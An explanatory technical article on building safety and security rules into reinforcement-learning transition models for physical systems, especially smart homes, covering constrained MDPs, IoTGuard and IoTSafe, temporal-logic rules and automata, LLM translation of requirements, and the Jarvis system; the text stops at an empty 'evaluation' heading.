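# Encoding safety and security constraints in reinforcement-learning transition models for physical systems

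## States, actions and transitions in a controlled physical system

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts on a system, observes the result, receives a numerical score, and gradually shifts towards choices that bring a higher total. Researchers have tried the method on many systems, including data-centre cooling, chemical reactors, mobile networks and home heating. In physical systems like these, unlike in a board game, some actions cause damage that no later score can repair, and some open the system to intruders. One family of remedies changes the transition model, which describes which situations can follow which. Engineers mark certain steps in the model as off limits, and the agent learns using only the steps that remain.

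### The basic terms

Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, set out the standard vocabulary in a chapter called *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. A state is a full description of the controlled system at one moment. In each state the agent picks an action, the system moves to a next state, and the agent receives a reward, which is always a single number. The move from one state to the next is a transition. A policy is the agent's way of choosing, written π(a | s): the probability of picking action a in state s. (Security engineers also use "policy" for a statement such as "the door stays locked at night". The plainer word for that is "rule".)

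The transition function, p(s′ | s, a), gives the probability that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. For each state and action, these probabilities add up to 1 over all possible next states. The states, actions, transition function and rewards make up a Markov decision process, or MDP. "Markov" means that the state must contain everything about the past that affects the future.

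One of the chapter's examples is a can-collecting robot whose battery is either high or low. Searching for cans with a high battery leaves it high with probability α and low with probability 1 − α. Waiting never drains the battery, so the probability of going from high to low while waiting is 0. The full table has one row for every combination of state, action and next state, including those with probability 0.

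### A home with 36 states

For example, a small home might have a door lock (locked or unlocked), a heater (off, on, or stuck on, a fault in which it no longer responds to commands), a smoke alarm (on or off) and occupants (awake at home, asleep or away). That gives 2 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 36 states. The agent has seven actions: lock, unlock, heater on, heater off, alarm on, alarm off, and wait. This makes 36 × 7 = 252 state-action pairs. Each pair needs a probability for each of the 36 possible next states, so the table for the whole transition function has 9,072 entries.

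Take one pair. The door is locked, the heater and the alarm are on, the occupants are awake, and the agent sends "heater off". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the heater obeys with probability 0.99 and jams with probability 0.01, and that independently the occupants fall asleep during this step with probability 0.05. Then four next states are possible:

- heater off, occupants awake: 0.9405
- heater off, occupants asleep: 0.0495
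- heater stuck on, occupants awake: 0.0095
- heater stuck on, occupants asleep: 0.0005

The other 32 entries for this pair are zero. Most of the 9,072 entries are zero, because a single step rarely changes more than one or two devices.

The table grows quickly. Suppose the owner adds devices with two states and two commands each, such as a second lock or a garage door:

| Home | States | Actions | State-action pairs | Table entries |
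|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 36 | 7 | 252 | 9,072 |
| One more device | 72 | 9 | 648 | 46,656 |
| Five more devices | 1,152 | 17 | 19,584 | 22,560,768 |
| Ten more devices | 36,864 | 27 | 995,328 | 36,691,771,392 |

Bertino and Nadjm-Tehrani (2025), in *Smart Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, also describe a smart home's state as a list of device states, so the number of possible home states is the product of the number of states for each device. Their agent can send one command to each device in the same step, which multiplies the number of actions too. In the small home, each of the three devices could then receive either of its two commands or none, giving 27 joint actions and 34,992 entries.

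The Markov condition also increases the number of states. If the price of electricity depends on the hour and affects the reward, the hour must be part of the state, and 36 states become 864. Industrial plants have far larger state spaces. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, point out that a single distillation column may have hundreds of state variables. Nobody could fill in a transition table of that size by hand, and a computer can store it only by leaving out the zeros or replacing the table with a formula.

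### Why an unconstrained learner tries harmful actions

The agent usually starts without the transition function and learns from experience which actions pay. Q-learning, a method from 1989 that remains a standard example, keeps a running estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward that follows from taking action a in state s. After each step, which yields a reward r and a next state s′, it corrects the estimate:

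Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state. The learning rate α sets how far one experience shifts the estimate, and the discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, sets how much future rewards count.

Suppose the home's agent earns reward for saving electricity, all estimates start at zero, α is 0.5, and switching off the smoke alarm saves one unit. After one trial, the estimate for "alarm off" in that state rises to 0.5, which ranks it above every action the agent has not yet tried there. No fire broke out during that step, so the update does not reflect the risk of fire.

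An agent that always took the action with the highest estimated value would settle on whichever action happened to yield a reward first. To prevent this, the agent usually explores at random. With a small probability ε it picks any action at random, and otherwise it takes the best one it knows. Exploration is hard to do without because, as Sutton and Barto's section on *Q-learning* explains, the estimates are sure to converge to the right values only if every pair of state and action keeps receiving updates. In the small home, six of the 252 pairs involve unlocking a locked door with nobody home, and six more involve switching off a working smoke alarm while the occupants sleep. To meet the convergence condition, the agent must try all twelve repeatedly.

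If the agent acts once a minute with ε = 0.1 and the home is empty for eight hours, random picks alone produce 480 × 0.1 ÷ 7, or about seven, unlock commands each day.

Good estimates do not solve the problem either. In the same section, Sutton and Barto place a simulated walker beside a cliff, with a reward of −1 for each step and −100 for a fall. Q-learning finds the shortest path, which runs along the edge, but the walker still falls occasionally because one move in ten is random. A related method that accounts for its own random moves learns a longer path away from the edge. After a fall, the simulated walker goes back to the start. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that conventional algorithms similarly assume that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other, and that this assumption fails wherever an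 agent cannot recover from a catastrophe.

Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) write in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that an exploring agent "will necessarily execute potentially devastatingly unsafe actions". Similarly, Mudgerikar, Bertino and colleagues warn in *A Security-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Framework for Software Defined Networks* that agents which explore a computer network without constraints can breach its security.

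One response is to let the agent make its mistakes in a simulator. Li, Thomas and colleagues (2021), in *RLOps*, recommend this for mobile networks, where a detailed digital copy of the network makes every failure reversible. They concede that any simulator only approximates the real system, so a policy learned there may not carry over. Simulation also does not correct a reward that favours the harmful action. If the reward counts only electricity use, an agent that learns in a perfect copy of the home will still switch off the alarm.

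### Two meanings of "transition probability"

The obvious fix is to give harmful transitions a probability of zero, and here the literature uses one phrase for two different things.

In an ordinary MDP, a transition probability is a physical fact about the system. Bloor and colleagues give the example of a chemical process at medium temperature. When the agent selects a high flow of coolant, the temperature drops with probability 90 per cent and, because of some disturbance, stays the same with probability 10 per cent. An engineer can measure these probabilities, or get them wrong, but cannot change them by editing a table.

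Bertino and Nadjm-Tehrani use the phrase differently. They write that unsafe or insecure transitions should have their probabilities set to zero, and they are describing Jarvis, a smart-home learning system that Mudgerikar and Bertino introduced in *Jarvis* (2020). Its "probability table" assigns equal values to allowed transitions and null to the rest, which governs the moves the agent may make while it explores. A separate deterministic function models the physics by fixing the next state of each device for each command.

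The difference shows up at the front door. If the agent sends "unlock" to an empty home, the door will almost certainly unlock, so the physical probability is close to 1. The permission for that move can still be 0. Both numbers are correct, and they belong in different places in the formula for how often a move from s to s′ occurs:

P(s → s′) = Σ π(a | s) p(s′ | s, a), summed over the actions a

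A permission changes π, the agent's choice. The physical chances are in p, and the name "transition function" properly belongs to them alone.

The transition graph is a weaker description that is often useful as well. It records which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. For the "heater off" command above, it would list the four next states without their probabilities. Brorholt and colleagues assume in their method that engineers know this graph but not the probabilities, which they consider much more realistic than assuming full knowledge. For example, an engineer can learn from the heater's manual that it can jam, but needs data to estimate how often.

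### Safety and security

A safety rule guards against physical harm, and a transition that breaks one is unsafe. In the small home, moving from "alarm on" to "alarm off" while the occupants sleep is unsafe. A security rule guards against unauthorised access or control, and a transition that breaks one is insecure. Moving from "locked" to "unlocked" with nobody home is insecure because anyone can then walk in, even though the move itself causes no physical damage.

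Sources do not always distinguish safety from security in the same way. Bertino and Nadjm-Tehrani include the locked front door among their safety rules, and give as a security rule that only authorised users should enable or disable devices. For mobile networks, Li and colleagues treat safety as maintaining service and avoiding a catastrophic loss of performance, and security as protecting data, applications and users' privacy from attack. The distinction matters in practice because the two kinds of rule need different information. The 36 states show whether the alarm is off while people sleep, but they do not record who sent a command, so a designer who wants the authorisation rule has to enlarge the state to include the sender.

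### Limiting the average instead

The main alternative leaves the transition model alone and counts the harm. Its simplest version subtracts a penalty from the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the standard objection: an agent facing a penalty of 100 for a collision may still collide if it expects more reward elsewhere, or if the penalty is on the wrong scale. A constrained MDP therefore keeps the two apart. Alongside the reward r it has a cost c, and the agent looks for the policy that solves

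maximise E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

where E denotes the average over all the ways a run can unfold and d is the limit. Li, Kim and Herbert (2026), in *Safe Score Matching*, still call this the standard formulation for learning in physical systems.

The weakness of a constraint on expected cumulative cost is that it never rules out any single transition, because it limits a total over many steps, averaged over many runs. Suppose the agent incurs a cost of 1 each time it unlocks the empty home, with no discounting, and the limit is 0.1 a day. A policy that unlocks the door once every ten days meets the limit, and so does one that keeps it locked for 99 days and then unlocks it ten times on the hundredth. If unlocking the door brings some reward, the best policy under the constraint will generally use the whole allowance.

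*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives a small example of how widely damage can vary between runs when only its average is constrained. An agent can go left, which earns reward and does an equal amount of damage, or go right, which ends the run. If the average damage may not exceed 5 units, the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 each time, which gives an average of 5. However, about one run in six does no damage, and about 13 per cent of runs do more than 10 units. If the limit of 5 must instead hold with probability 1, the best policy does exactly 5 units of damage in every run.

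Discounting also gives later violations less weight, which is a problem for a system that runs all day. With γ at 0.99 and one step a minute, a violation a little over eight hours into the run counts less than a hundredth as much as the same violation at the start.

A limit on the expected number of violations still gives some protection, because the probability of at least one violation can never exceed that number. Wachi and colleagues use this inequality to relate different constraints to each other. An undiscounted limit of 0.1 violations a day, for example, guarantees at least a 90% chance that a day passes without one. The guarantee disappears once the limit reaches 1, and research benchmarks often set it far higher. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, cite a typical value of 25. They consider such limits appropriate for wear or battery use, where a nonzero total is acceptable,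 but misplaced where any nonzero total means a catastrophe. Bloor and colleagues call constraints in expectation typically insufficient for most engineering systems.

A limit on average cost usually allows some violations, but it forbids them when costs are never negative and the limit is exactly zero, because the average can then be zero only if violations have probability zero. Wagner and colleagues build their method on this. Low and Kumar (2024) say in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* that designers struggle to put numbers on safety costs. A zero limit removes this difficulty, since any positive number will do. The prohibition covers only the finished policy. Wagner and colleagues assume that training takes place in a simulator or some other controlled setting, and leave safe exploration out of scope. They also report that existing methods work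 poorly with a zero limit. Many turn the constraint back into a penalty with an adjustable weight, and the resulting policies tend to be unsafe when the weight is small and barely able to do the task when it is large.

One of the stricter formulations that Wachi and colleagues list requires the cost at every step to stay within its threshold with probability 1. With a threshold of zero, it forbids the unlock command in the empty home throughout training. Restrictions on individual moves also apply at each step, whether they are set by a table of permissions or by a shield, a component that lets the agent choose only among acceptable actions.

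## Writing the safety and security rules before training

A table of permissions needs an entry for every transition before the agent starts exploring. Bertino and Nadjm-Tehrani therefore want engineers to identify the safety and security rules first and fill in the table afterwards. One of their example rules is that the front door must be locked when the house is empty or everyone in it is asleep. Another is that the security system and the fire alarm must always be on. In the small home, the door rule forbids 12 of the 36 states and the alarm rule forbids 18. Six states break both rules, so 24 are forbidden in total. Every transition into one of them gets a zero, so these two rules fill in 252 × 24 = 6,048 of the table's 9,072 entries.

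Q-learning values each state by the best action available there. If an engineer forbids that action after training, the estimates for all the states leading up to it stay too high, and the agent keeps heading for a reward it can no longer collect. A rule added after training may also depend on information missing from the state, in which case the agent has to learn again from scratch with a larger table.

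Manufacturers of industrial machines also have a legal reason to write the rules first. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) on machinery requires them to set the limits of the safety functions in a risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. Control systems with "self-evolving behaviour", which would include an agent that continues learning in use, must also keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. Software that performs a safety function must also record data on its safety decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.

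According to the European Parliament's summary of the law, *Regulation on machinery products*, a third party must assess any safety component that evolves through machine learning. This requirement seems not to apply to a fixed list of forbidden transitions, which does not evolve, but it might apply to a shield that keeps learning what to permit. Much of a smart home is exempt, because the regulation leaves out household appliances that the EU's directives on low-voltage and radio equipment already cover.

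### Kinds of rules

A rule that forbids a state is the easiest kind to check, because it requires only the current device readings. But the agent cannot always obey it. If the last person to leave forgets to lock the door, the home enters a forbidden state even though the agent did nothing. That transition is uncontrollable, meaning that the controller cannot prevent it by withholding an action.

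A rule can instead forbid a transition but allow its end state. "The agent must not unlock the door of an empty house" forbids the move from locked to unlocked, but allows the door to be unlocked if the owner forgot to lock it. This rule removes six of the 252 state-action pairs. All six are the agent's own commands, so the agent can always comply.

Authorisation rules specify who may command a device. Bertino and Nadjm-Tehrani give the example that only a device's administrator, or someone to whom an administrator has delegated the right, may approve new software for it. Checking this rule requires the state to include the sender and the delegations in force. In the Jarvis smart-home system, each device has a set of authorised users that depends on the device's location and group.

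Other rules concern time and order. An obvious rule for the forgetful owner is that the door must be locked within one step after the last person leaves. The 36 states are not enough to check this rule, because "empty and unlocked" is the same state whether the owner left a minute ago or yesterday. Bertino and Nadjm-Tehrani acknowledge a similar limit in Jarvis, which chooses actions from the current state and the time, and suggest adding more information about time to the state.

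### IoTGuard's language and its 36 rules

Smart-home platforms run many small apps that react to events, for instance by turning on the lights when a sensor detects smoke. *IOTGUARD* (Celik, Tan and McDaniel, 2019) describes a system that checks the actions of such apps against a list of rules before any device carries them out. The system doesn't use reinforcement learning, but a learning agent needs the same sort of rules.

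Each rule in its language begins with "restrict" or "allow". A list of events and conditions follows, and then a list of device states:

restrict : userNotPresent : doorUnlocked

restrict : : securitySystemOff

The upper line forbids an unlocked door when the user is absent. The lower line lists no events, so the security system must stay on no matter what happens. A clause applies only when everything listed in it is true.

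To enforce the rules, IoTGuard adds code to each app. Before the app acts on a device, this code sends the triggering event and the intended action to a server and waits for approval. The server links two apps whenever one app's action triggers the other, and searches for paths from an event to a forbidden result. In one test, an app responded to smoke by turning on the lights. A second app responded to the lights by setting the house to "home" mode, and a third responded to the new mode by trying to lock the door. Each app looks harmless alone, but together they would have locked the door during a fire, so IoTGuard blocked the lock command.

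Thirty of the 36 rules concern particular devices. One is almost identical to Bertino and Nadjm-Tehrani's front-door rule. Others forbid running the heater and air conditioner together, or require the water valve to close when there is a leak. Four more rules apply to any device. For example, apps must not trigger each other in an endless loop. The last two are security rules for apps connected to online services. One forbids events that outsiders control from changing a trusted device, and the other forbids actions that make private information public.

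Several of the thirty rules concern comfort more than safety, such as the rule that a light must be on when the user arrives home. An engineer who copied the whole list into a table of permissions would prevent the agent from making some of the savings the owner installed it to make.

Celik and colleagues first tested IoTGuard on 20 flawed apps they had written, and it stopped all 12 violations. They then ran 65 published apps in a simulated home with 29 devices. None of the apps for SmartThings, Samsung's smart-home platform, broke a rule on its own, but some combinations did. For example, the heater and the air conditioner ran at the same time when the user entered the same temperature threshold in two apps. One app from IFTTT, a service that connects devices to websites, broke the rule on outside control by turning on a light whenever anyone tweeted #ChristmasSpirit.

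IoTGuard enforced eleven rules on the published apps. It blocked 18 device states in the tests where apps shared devices, although the abstract gives a total of 16. The checks added about 90 milliseconds, or 17 per cent, to an app's response time.

The tests are good evidence that IoTGuard can enforce a rule once somebody has written it. They are weaker evidence on whether 36 rules are enough, because Celik and colleagues derived the rules from the same apps they used in the evaluation.

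### Interactions that travel through the room

IoTGuard connects two apps only if they share a device or a software event, so it misses effects that travel through air, light or movement. *IOTSAFE* (Ding, Hu and Cheng, 2021) describes a home where the windows must stay shut when nobody is in. One app opens a window above 85°F (29°C). When a sensor detects motion, another app sets the house to "stay" mode, which means that someone is home. An attacker who controls only the robot vacuum can start it while the owner is out. The sensor detects the robot, the mode changes to "stay", and the window can now open in an empty house.

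A transition model can also omit this chain. Jarvis computes each device's next state separately, so its model cannot represent a vacuum cleaner changing a motion sensor's reading, and nobody can mark that transition as insecure.

Ding and colleagues' system, IoTSafe, looks for these interactions in two stages. It first reads the code of the installed apps and lists the interactions that could occur between devices in the same room. It then switches devices on, waits for the sensors to report, and records an interaction if a reading changes by more than its normal fluctuation. To save time, it tests together devices that have independent effects, such as a lamp and a heater. It leaves out locks, sprinklers and other devices that would be dangerous to test.

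In a three-room home with 33 devices, the list drawn from the apps' code contained 130 possible interactions. Simultaneous testing cut the test time from more than three and a half hours to two. The tests found 39 real interactions, 17 of which were not on the list, including the effect of a television on a light sensor. Rules based only on the code would therefore have guarded against many interactions that never happen in that home and missed some that do.

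Heat causes a further problem, because it lingers. Suppose a rule turns off the heater in a baby's room at 82°F. The room may still reach 85°F, since the heater stays hot for a while and ordinary sensors may report only every 8 to 15 minutes. IoTSafe therefore predicts the change in temperature from time t₁ to time t₂:

ΔT = P (t₂ − t₁) / β

Here P is the device's heating power, and β is a constant that depends on the volume and heat capacity of the room's air. IoTSafe estimates the unknown values from its test data and applies the rule to the predicted temperature. In a test with a limit of 80°F, a system that used only sensor readings let the room reach 84°F, and the heat could persist for 75 minutes. IoTSafe used its prediction to turn off the heater 18 minutes ahead, and the room did not overheat.

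IoTSafe predicted 49 of the 55 readings above the limit in the three-room home in advance (89%). Ding and colleagues report an accuracy of "nearly 96%" by including four more warnings, which count only if a delay of up to three minutes is acceptable.

### Rules as formulas

Linear temporal logic (LTL) has operators for expressing "within one step" and "until", which IoTGuard's lists of events and states lack. An LTL formula describes an infinite sequence of states. It combines facts that are true or false in each state, such as "locked" or "empty", using ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then). It can also use operators for time: G (always from now on), F (now or at some later point), X (in the next state) and U (until).

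The front-door rule for an empty house forbids certain states:

G(empty → locked)

In every state, if the home is empty, the door is locked. A forbidden transition needs X:

G((asleep ∧ alarm) → X alarm)

Whenever the occupants are asleep and the smoke alarm is on, the alarm is still on in the next state. A third formula looks like a sensible rule for the forgetful owner:

G(empty → F locked)

No finite record of events can prove that an agent broke the rule "whenever the home is empty, the door is locked then or later", because the agent might still lock the door tomorrow. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) therefore restrict their method to safety formulas, which are formulas whose every violation is certain after a finite number of steps. They call a history that has reached that point a bad prefix, since nothing that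 happens afterwards can undo the violation.

"The door is locked within one step after the last person leaves" is a safety rule in this sense, but the English leaves two questions open. Does the duty lapse if somebody comes back before the step is over? And must the door stay locked afterwards? Suppose the owner answers yes to the former and leaves the latter to the separate ban on unlocking an empty house. The formula is then:

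G( (¬empty ∧ X empty) → X( locked ∨ X(locked ∨ ¬empty) ) )

If the home is occupied now and empty in the next state, the door is locked in that state or the one after it, unless someone is back by then.

### From the formula to an automaton

A controller cannot inspect an endless sequence, but it can run an automaton, a simple machine with a finite number of states that reads the history one step at a time. Every safety formula has an automaton that reaches a marked state exactly when the history so far is a bad prefix. For the door rule, an engineer can build it in four steps:

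1. Reduce each of the 36 system states to the facts in the formula. Only three cases matter: someone is home, the home is empty with the door locked, or the home is empty with the door unlocked.
2. Group together all histories after which the formula makes the same demands on the future. Each group becomes one state of the automaton.
3. Work out which group each of the three cases leads to next.
4. Mark the group whose demands no future can meet.

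This gives four automaton states. In "Occupied", someone is home and the rule demands nothing yet. In "Waiting", the last person has just left an unlocked door behind. "Settled" means that the home is empty and the agent or the owner locked the door in time. "Violated" is the marked state. The automaton starts in "Occupied", on the assumption that someone is home at the beginning. Its moves are:

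| Current automaton state | Someone is home | Empty, door locked | Empty, door unlocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupied | Occupied | Settled | Waiting |
| Waiting | Occupied | Settled | Violated |
| Settled | Occupied | Settled | Settled |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

The bottom right entry for "Settled" reflects the owner's answer about later unlocking. If someone unlocks the empty house's door an hour later, this automaton does not react, and only the separate ban applies.

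Joining the automaton to the home gives a model whose states are pairs (s, q), where s is one of the home's 36 states and q is the automaton's state. When the home moves to s′, the automaton moves to the state that the table gives for s′. The probability of moving from (s, q) to (s′, q′) under action a is therefore p(s′ | s, a) if q′ is that state, and 0 otherwise. The joined model satisfies the Markov condition again because q records the part of the past that the rule depends on.

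In principle there are 36 × 4 = 144 joined states, but most of them cannot occur. "Waiting", for instance, never goes with a locked door. Apart from violations, 42 remain:

- 24 with someone home, all in "Occupied"
- 6 with the home empty and the door locked, all in "Settled"
- 6 with the home empty and the door unlocked, in "Waiting"
- the same 6 states of the home again, in "Settled"

Suppose the occupants are awake, the door is unlocked, and the agent waits. The last person then leaves, which puts the automaton in "Waiting". If the agent sends "lock" next and the lock works, the automaton moves to "Settled". If it sends any of its other six commands and nobody returns, the automaton moves to "Violated". The rule about history thus becomes a ban on 36 state-action pairs, six commands in each of the six "Waiting" states. A lock that sometimes jams can lead to a violation even after the right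 command, which is one reason Hamel-De le Court and colleagues attach a probability threshold to the formula.

Longer deadlines need more memory. Each extra step adds one waiting state to the automaton and six states to the joined model. With one step a minute, a one-hour deadline gives 396 joined states instead of 42. A second rule about time needs its own automaton, and in the worst case the numbers of states multiply.

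### Translating plain language into formulas

Few homeowners could write the formula for the door, so several researchers have tried using language models to write such formulas. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, gave six models 15 requirements from real software documents. Each model translated each requirement five times, and the researchers checked all 450 formulas by hand. On a single attempt, the success rate ranged from 63 per cent for GPT 5-mini to 83 per cent for GPT 5.2. Given five attempts, the models produced at least one correct formula for 87 to 93 per cent of the requirements, but someone who understands the logic then has to identify the correct one.

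The failures clustered in the kinds of sentence that security rules tend to use. One requirement allowed a manual override except under two conditions, and the models got it right only 17 per cent of the time. Their usual mistake was to reverse the "if". The same mistake with the front door would turn "the agent may unlock the door except when the home is empty" into:

G(¬empty → mayUnlock)

This formula permits unlocking when someone is home but doesn't forbid it when the home is empty. In logic, an "if … then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, so the agent could unlock the empty house without violating the formula. The correct version is G(unlock → ¬empty), which means the agent sends "unlock" only when someone is home.

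Another requirement let only the person who started a call speak, while the others could only listen. The models succeeded 27 per cent of the time and often left out one of the two roles. An authorisation rule, such as one that lets residents unlock the door but guests only lock it, has the same structure.

Of the wrong formulas, 23 could evaluate to true while the system was violating the requirement. This is the worst kind of error for a safety rule, because the rule never blocks anything and nobody has a reason to check it again.

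An earlier paper, *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), found a similar weakness when it tested GPT-4o on 112 requirements from two aerospace systems. The model picked out 98.5 per cent of the basic facts, but had trouble combining them, especially where the timing was only implied. In one case it read "unless" as a simple "not" when the engineers meant "until".

Newer models now exist and may well do better, although Newcomb and Ochoa expect the pattern of errors to persist even as the ranking of models changes. They recommend checking by hand every formula that contains an "if". They also suggest, but did not test, giving the model a fixed list of basic facts. In a transition model, the state variables already provide that list.

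### Missing facts, conflicts and gaps

Even a correct formula can't be enforced if the state lacks the facts it mentions. One of IoTGuard's rules requires the door to be unlocked when there is smoke. The small home's state records whether the smoke alarm is switched on, but not whether it detects smoke, so no table over the 36 states can enforce that rule. Official guidance has the same problem. In *Defining Actionable Rules for Verifying IOT Safety and Security*, Ibrahim, Majumdar and colleagues (2020) describe a wide gap between high-level security recommendations, such as those of the US standards agency NIST, and the sensor readings, logs and settings that devices actually hold. They propose deriving checkable rules from the recommendations automatically.

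Using a proxy for a missing fact can be worse than leaving the fact out, because the rule then appears to work. In the vacuum-cleaner attack, the house enforced a rule about windows, but the rule treated "stay" mode as a sign that someone was home, and the robot alone could set that mode.

Rules can also contradict each other. Hall's survey, *On Operational Policy Conflict Detection and Resolution in CPS-IoT systems*, separates conflicts over whether an action is required or forbidden from conflicts over goals. If one rule turns the heating off after working hours and another turns it on, software can detect the clash without any information about what heating is for. If one controller aims for 75 degrees and another for 80, both call for the heating to be on, and only someone who knows what the numbers mean can see the problem. An engineer can find some conflicts by comparing the rules,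 but others appear only in circumstances that may never arise.

Two of the rules in IoTGuard's list can conflict. The door must be locked while the user sleeps, and it must be unlocked when there is smoke. If a fire starts while the user is asleep, either state of the door breaks one of the rules. In a table of permissions, such a conflict can leave the agent with no allowed action.

Celik and colleagues discuss a similar case with a water valve. Smoke should open it to feed the sprinklers, and a leak should close it. IoTGuard prompts the user to decide in advance how to resolve this conflict. Without a decision, it either follows the first matching rule or prompts the user at the time, and a prompt is little help if the user is asleep. Ding and colleagues assume that the rules don't conflict. One of their ready-made rules solves the valve problem by closing the valve after a leak only if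 there is no smoke. However, their optional rules for individual devices include one that opens the valve on smoke and another that closes it whenever the water sensor is wet, even if there is smoke. A user who turns on both reintroduces the conflict.

Refusing an action whenever rules disagree can also be unsafe. Rei, a rule language that Hall describes, does this when its administrator has set no priority. Refusal would be safe for the sleeping family only if the door were already unlocked. Even a single rule can cause harm in a situation its author did not foresee. In an example from Celik and colleagues, a security guard needs to enter while the owner is on holiday, but a rule against unlocking the door keeps the guard out.

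Finally, any list of rules is incomplete, and the effect of an omission depends on whether the list forbids or allows transitions. If it lists forbidden transitions, the agent may make any transition left out. For example, if the owner adds a garage door and the only rule covers the front door, the agent may open the garage while the house is empty. If it lists allowed transitions, an omission reduces convenience or savings instead, at least where doing nothing is safe. Bertino and Nadjm-Tehrani suggest borrowing rules from homes with similar devices to reduce the work. The list of allowed transitions is still far too long to write by hand, so Jarvis compiles it from records of what the residents do.

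## Learning the allowed transitions from observed behaviour

Jarvis is based on the assumption that what residents normally do in their home is safe. It records their actions for a while, permits those they take often enough, and forbids the rest. *A Policy-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Mudgerikar, Bertino and colleagues, 2020), from the same year, describes a learning environment that keeps an agent's exploration within given safety and security rules, and reports that it was effective in initial experiments. Jarvis also restricts exploration, but it learns the restrictions from the residents' recorded actions.

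### From the residents' actions to a table

Bertino and Nadjm-Tehrani describe how Jarvis models each device as a finite-state machine, which combines a list of the device's possible states with a fixed next state for each command. Most commands come from apps. Jarvis records manual actions, such as turning a key, in the same form by treating them as commands from an extra, imaginary app.

The user then sets up a learning phase, in which they perform or approve actions and must make sure that these comply with the safety and security rules. Jarvis records each action as a pair with the state of the whole home just before it. It needs the state because the command alone isn't enough to tell whether an action is safe, since "unlock" is the same command whether a resident sends it from the hallway or a burglar sends it to an empty house.

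Some of the recorded moves are accidents. A heater may switch on because of a loose contact, or a resident may press the wrong button. The user labels examples of these harmless anomalies, either as they happen or afterwards, and a neural network learns to recognise similar ones, so that Jarvis does not report every malfunction as a safety violation. Bertino and Nadjm-Tehrani do not say whether a move that the network flags still counts towards the table. If it doesn't, the agent is not allowed to make that move, but Jarvis will not report a violation when it happens by accident.

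Finally, Jarvis counts how often each pair occurred. Pairs whose count exceeds a threshold receive equal probabilities, and all others receive null.

### A small count table

Suppose the small home has a learning phase of four weeks and a threshold of 5. The counts below are invented, and the smoke alarm is on in every row.

| State | Action | Count | Table entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked, heater off, awake | unlock | 61 | 1/4 |
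| Locked, heater off, awake | heater on | 22 | 1/4 |
| Locked, heater off, awake | alarm off | 9 | 1/4 |
| Locked, heater on, asleep | heater off | 24 | 1/2 |
| Locked, heater off, away | heater on | 12 | 1/2 |
| Locked, heater off, away | unlock | 4 | null |
| Unlocked, heater off, away | lock | 3 | null |

The residents also waited many times in each of these four states, so waiting passes everywhere and takes the remaining share.

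On four occasions the owner unlocked the empty house by phone to let a courier leave a parcel. The threshold rightly keeps the agent from copying this, but it also excludes the three occasions on which the owner forgot to lock up and did it by phone later. The agent may therefore only wait when the house is empty and the door is open. A threshold of 2 would let it lock the door, but any threshold low enough to allow this would also let it unlock the empty house, because the owner did that more often.

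The residents switched off the smoke alarm nine times while frying food. That transition counts as allowed, although it breaks the rule that the alarm must always be on. A threshold of 9 would exclude it, but only because the residents did not switch off the alarm more often.

The fractions in the table are not physical chances. "Heater off" has the entry 1/2 because it is one of two permitted actions in that state. Neither the table nor Jarvis's deterministic device model has a place for the heater's 1 per cent chance of jamming. The entries do not preserve the residents' habits either, since "unlock" and "alarm off" both get 1/4 although one occurred almost seven times as often as the other. All that survives of a count is whether it exceeded the threshold, so the table works as a list of permitted moves. (How much a count of 3 or 9 reveals about a true probability is a separate, statistical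 problem.)

### The reward and the training

The table determines which moves the agent may make, and the reward determines which of them it prefers. Users find it hard to put a number on the benefit of an action, partly because the benefit depends on things like the price of electricity. Jarvis therefore estimates the reward from the user's stated priorities and past behaviour:

R(S, A, t) = Σⱼ fⱼ Fⱼ(S, A, t) − (I / kT) Σᵢ ωᵢ(sᵢ, a) (t − t′)

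The sum over j is the utility. Each Fⱼ scores one goal, such as low energy cost or a comfortable temperature, and the user sets its weight fⱼ. The sum over i is the total discomfort, or "dis-utility", across the k devices. The residents usually take the action at time t′, and ωᵢ is the discomfort for each unit of time that the agent acts earlier or later than that. T is the length of a training run, called an episode, and I is the interval between steps.

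In an example with one-hour episodes and one step a minute, I / kT is 1/180 for the home's three devices. The user gives energy cost a weight of 0.7 and temperature a weight of 0.3. In a certain minute, leaving the heater off scores 0.8 for cost and 0.4 for temperature, a utility of 0.68. Turning it on scores 0.5 and 0.8, a utility of 0.59. If ω for the heater is 0.9, each minute past the usual heating time reduces the reward for leaving it off by 0.9 ÷ 180 = 0.005. The agent should therefore delay the heating by up to 18 minutes if only that minute's reward is considered, because the reduction then equals the 0.09 difference in utility.

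Neither sum penalises danger, so safety depends entirely on the table. In their version for computer networks, Mudgerikar and colleagues instead put security into the reward, using learned signatures of known attacks.

The agent trains in a simulated home built from the device models. It may choose only permitted moves, even when it explores at random. Jarvis stores these experiences and replays random batches of them to train a neural network, which estimates Q for each state, action and time. Allowing forbidden moves in the simulation would inflate these estimates, just as adding a rule after training does, even though the moves could not hurt anyone there. The simulated heater never jams, so the agent gets no practice with a jammed one.

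### The evaluation

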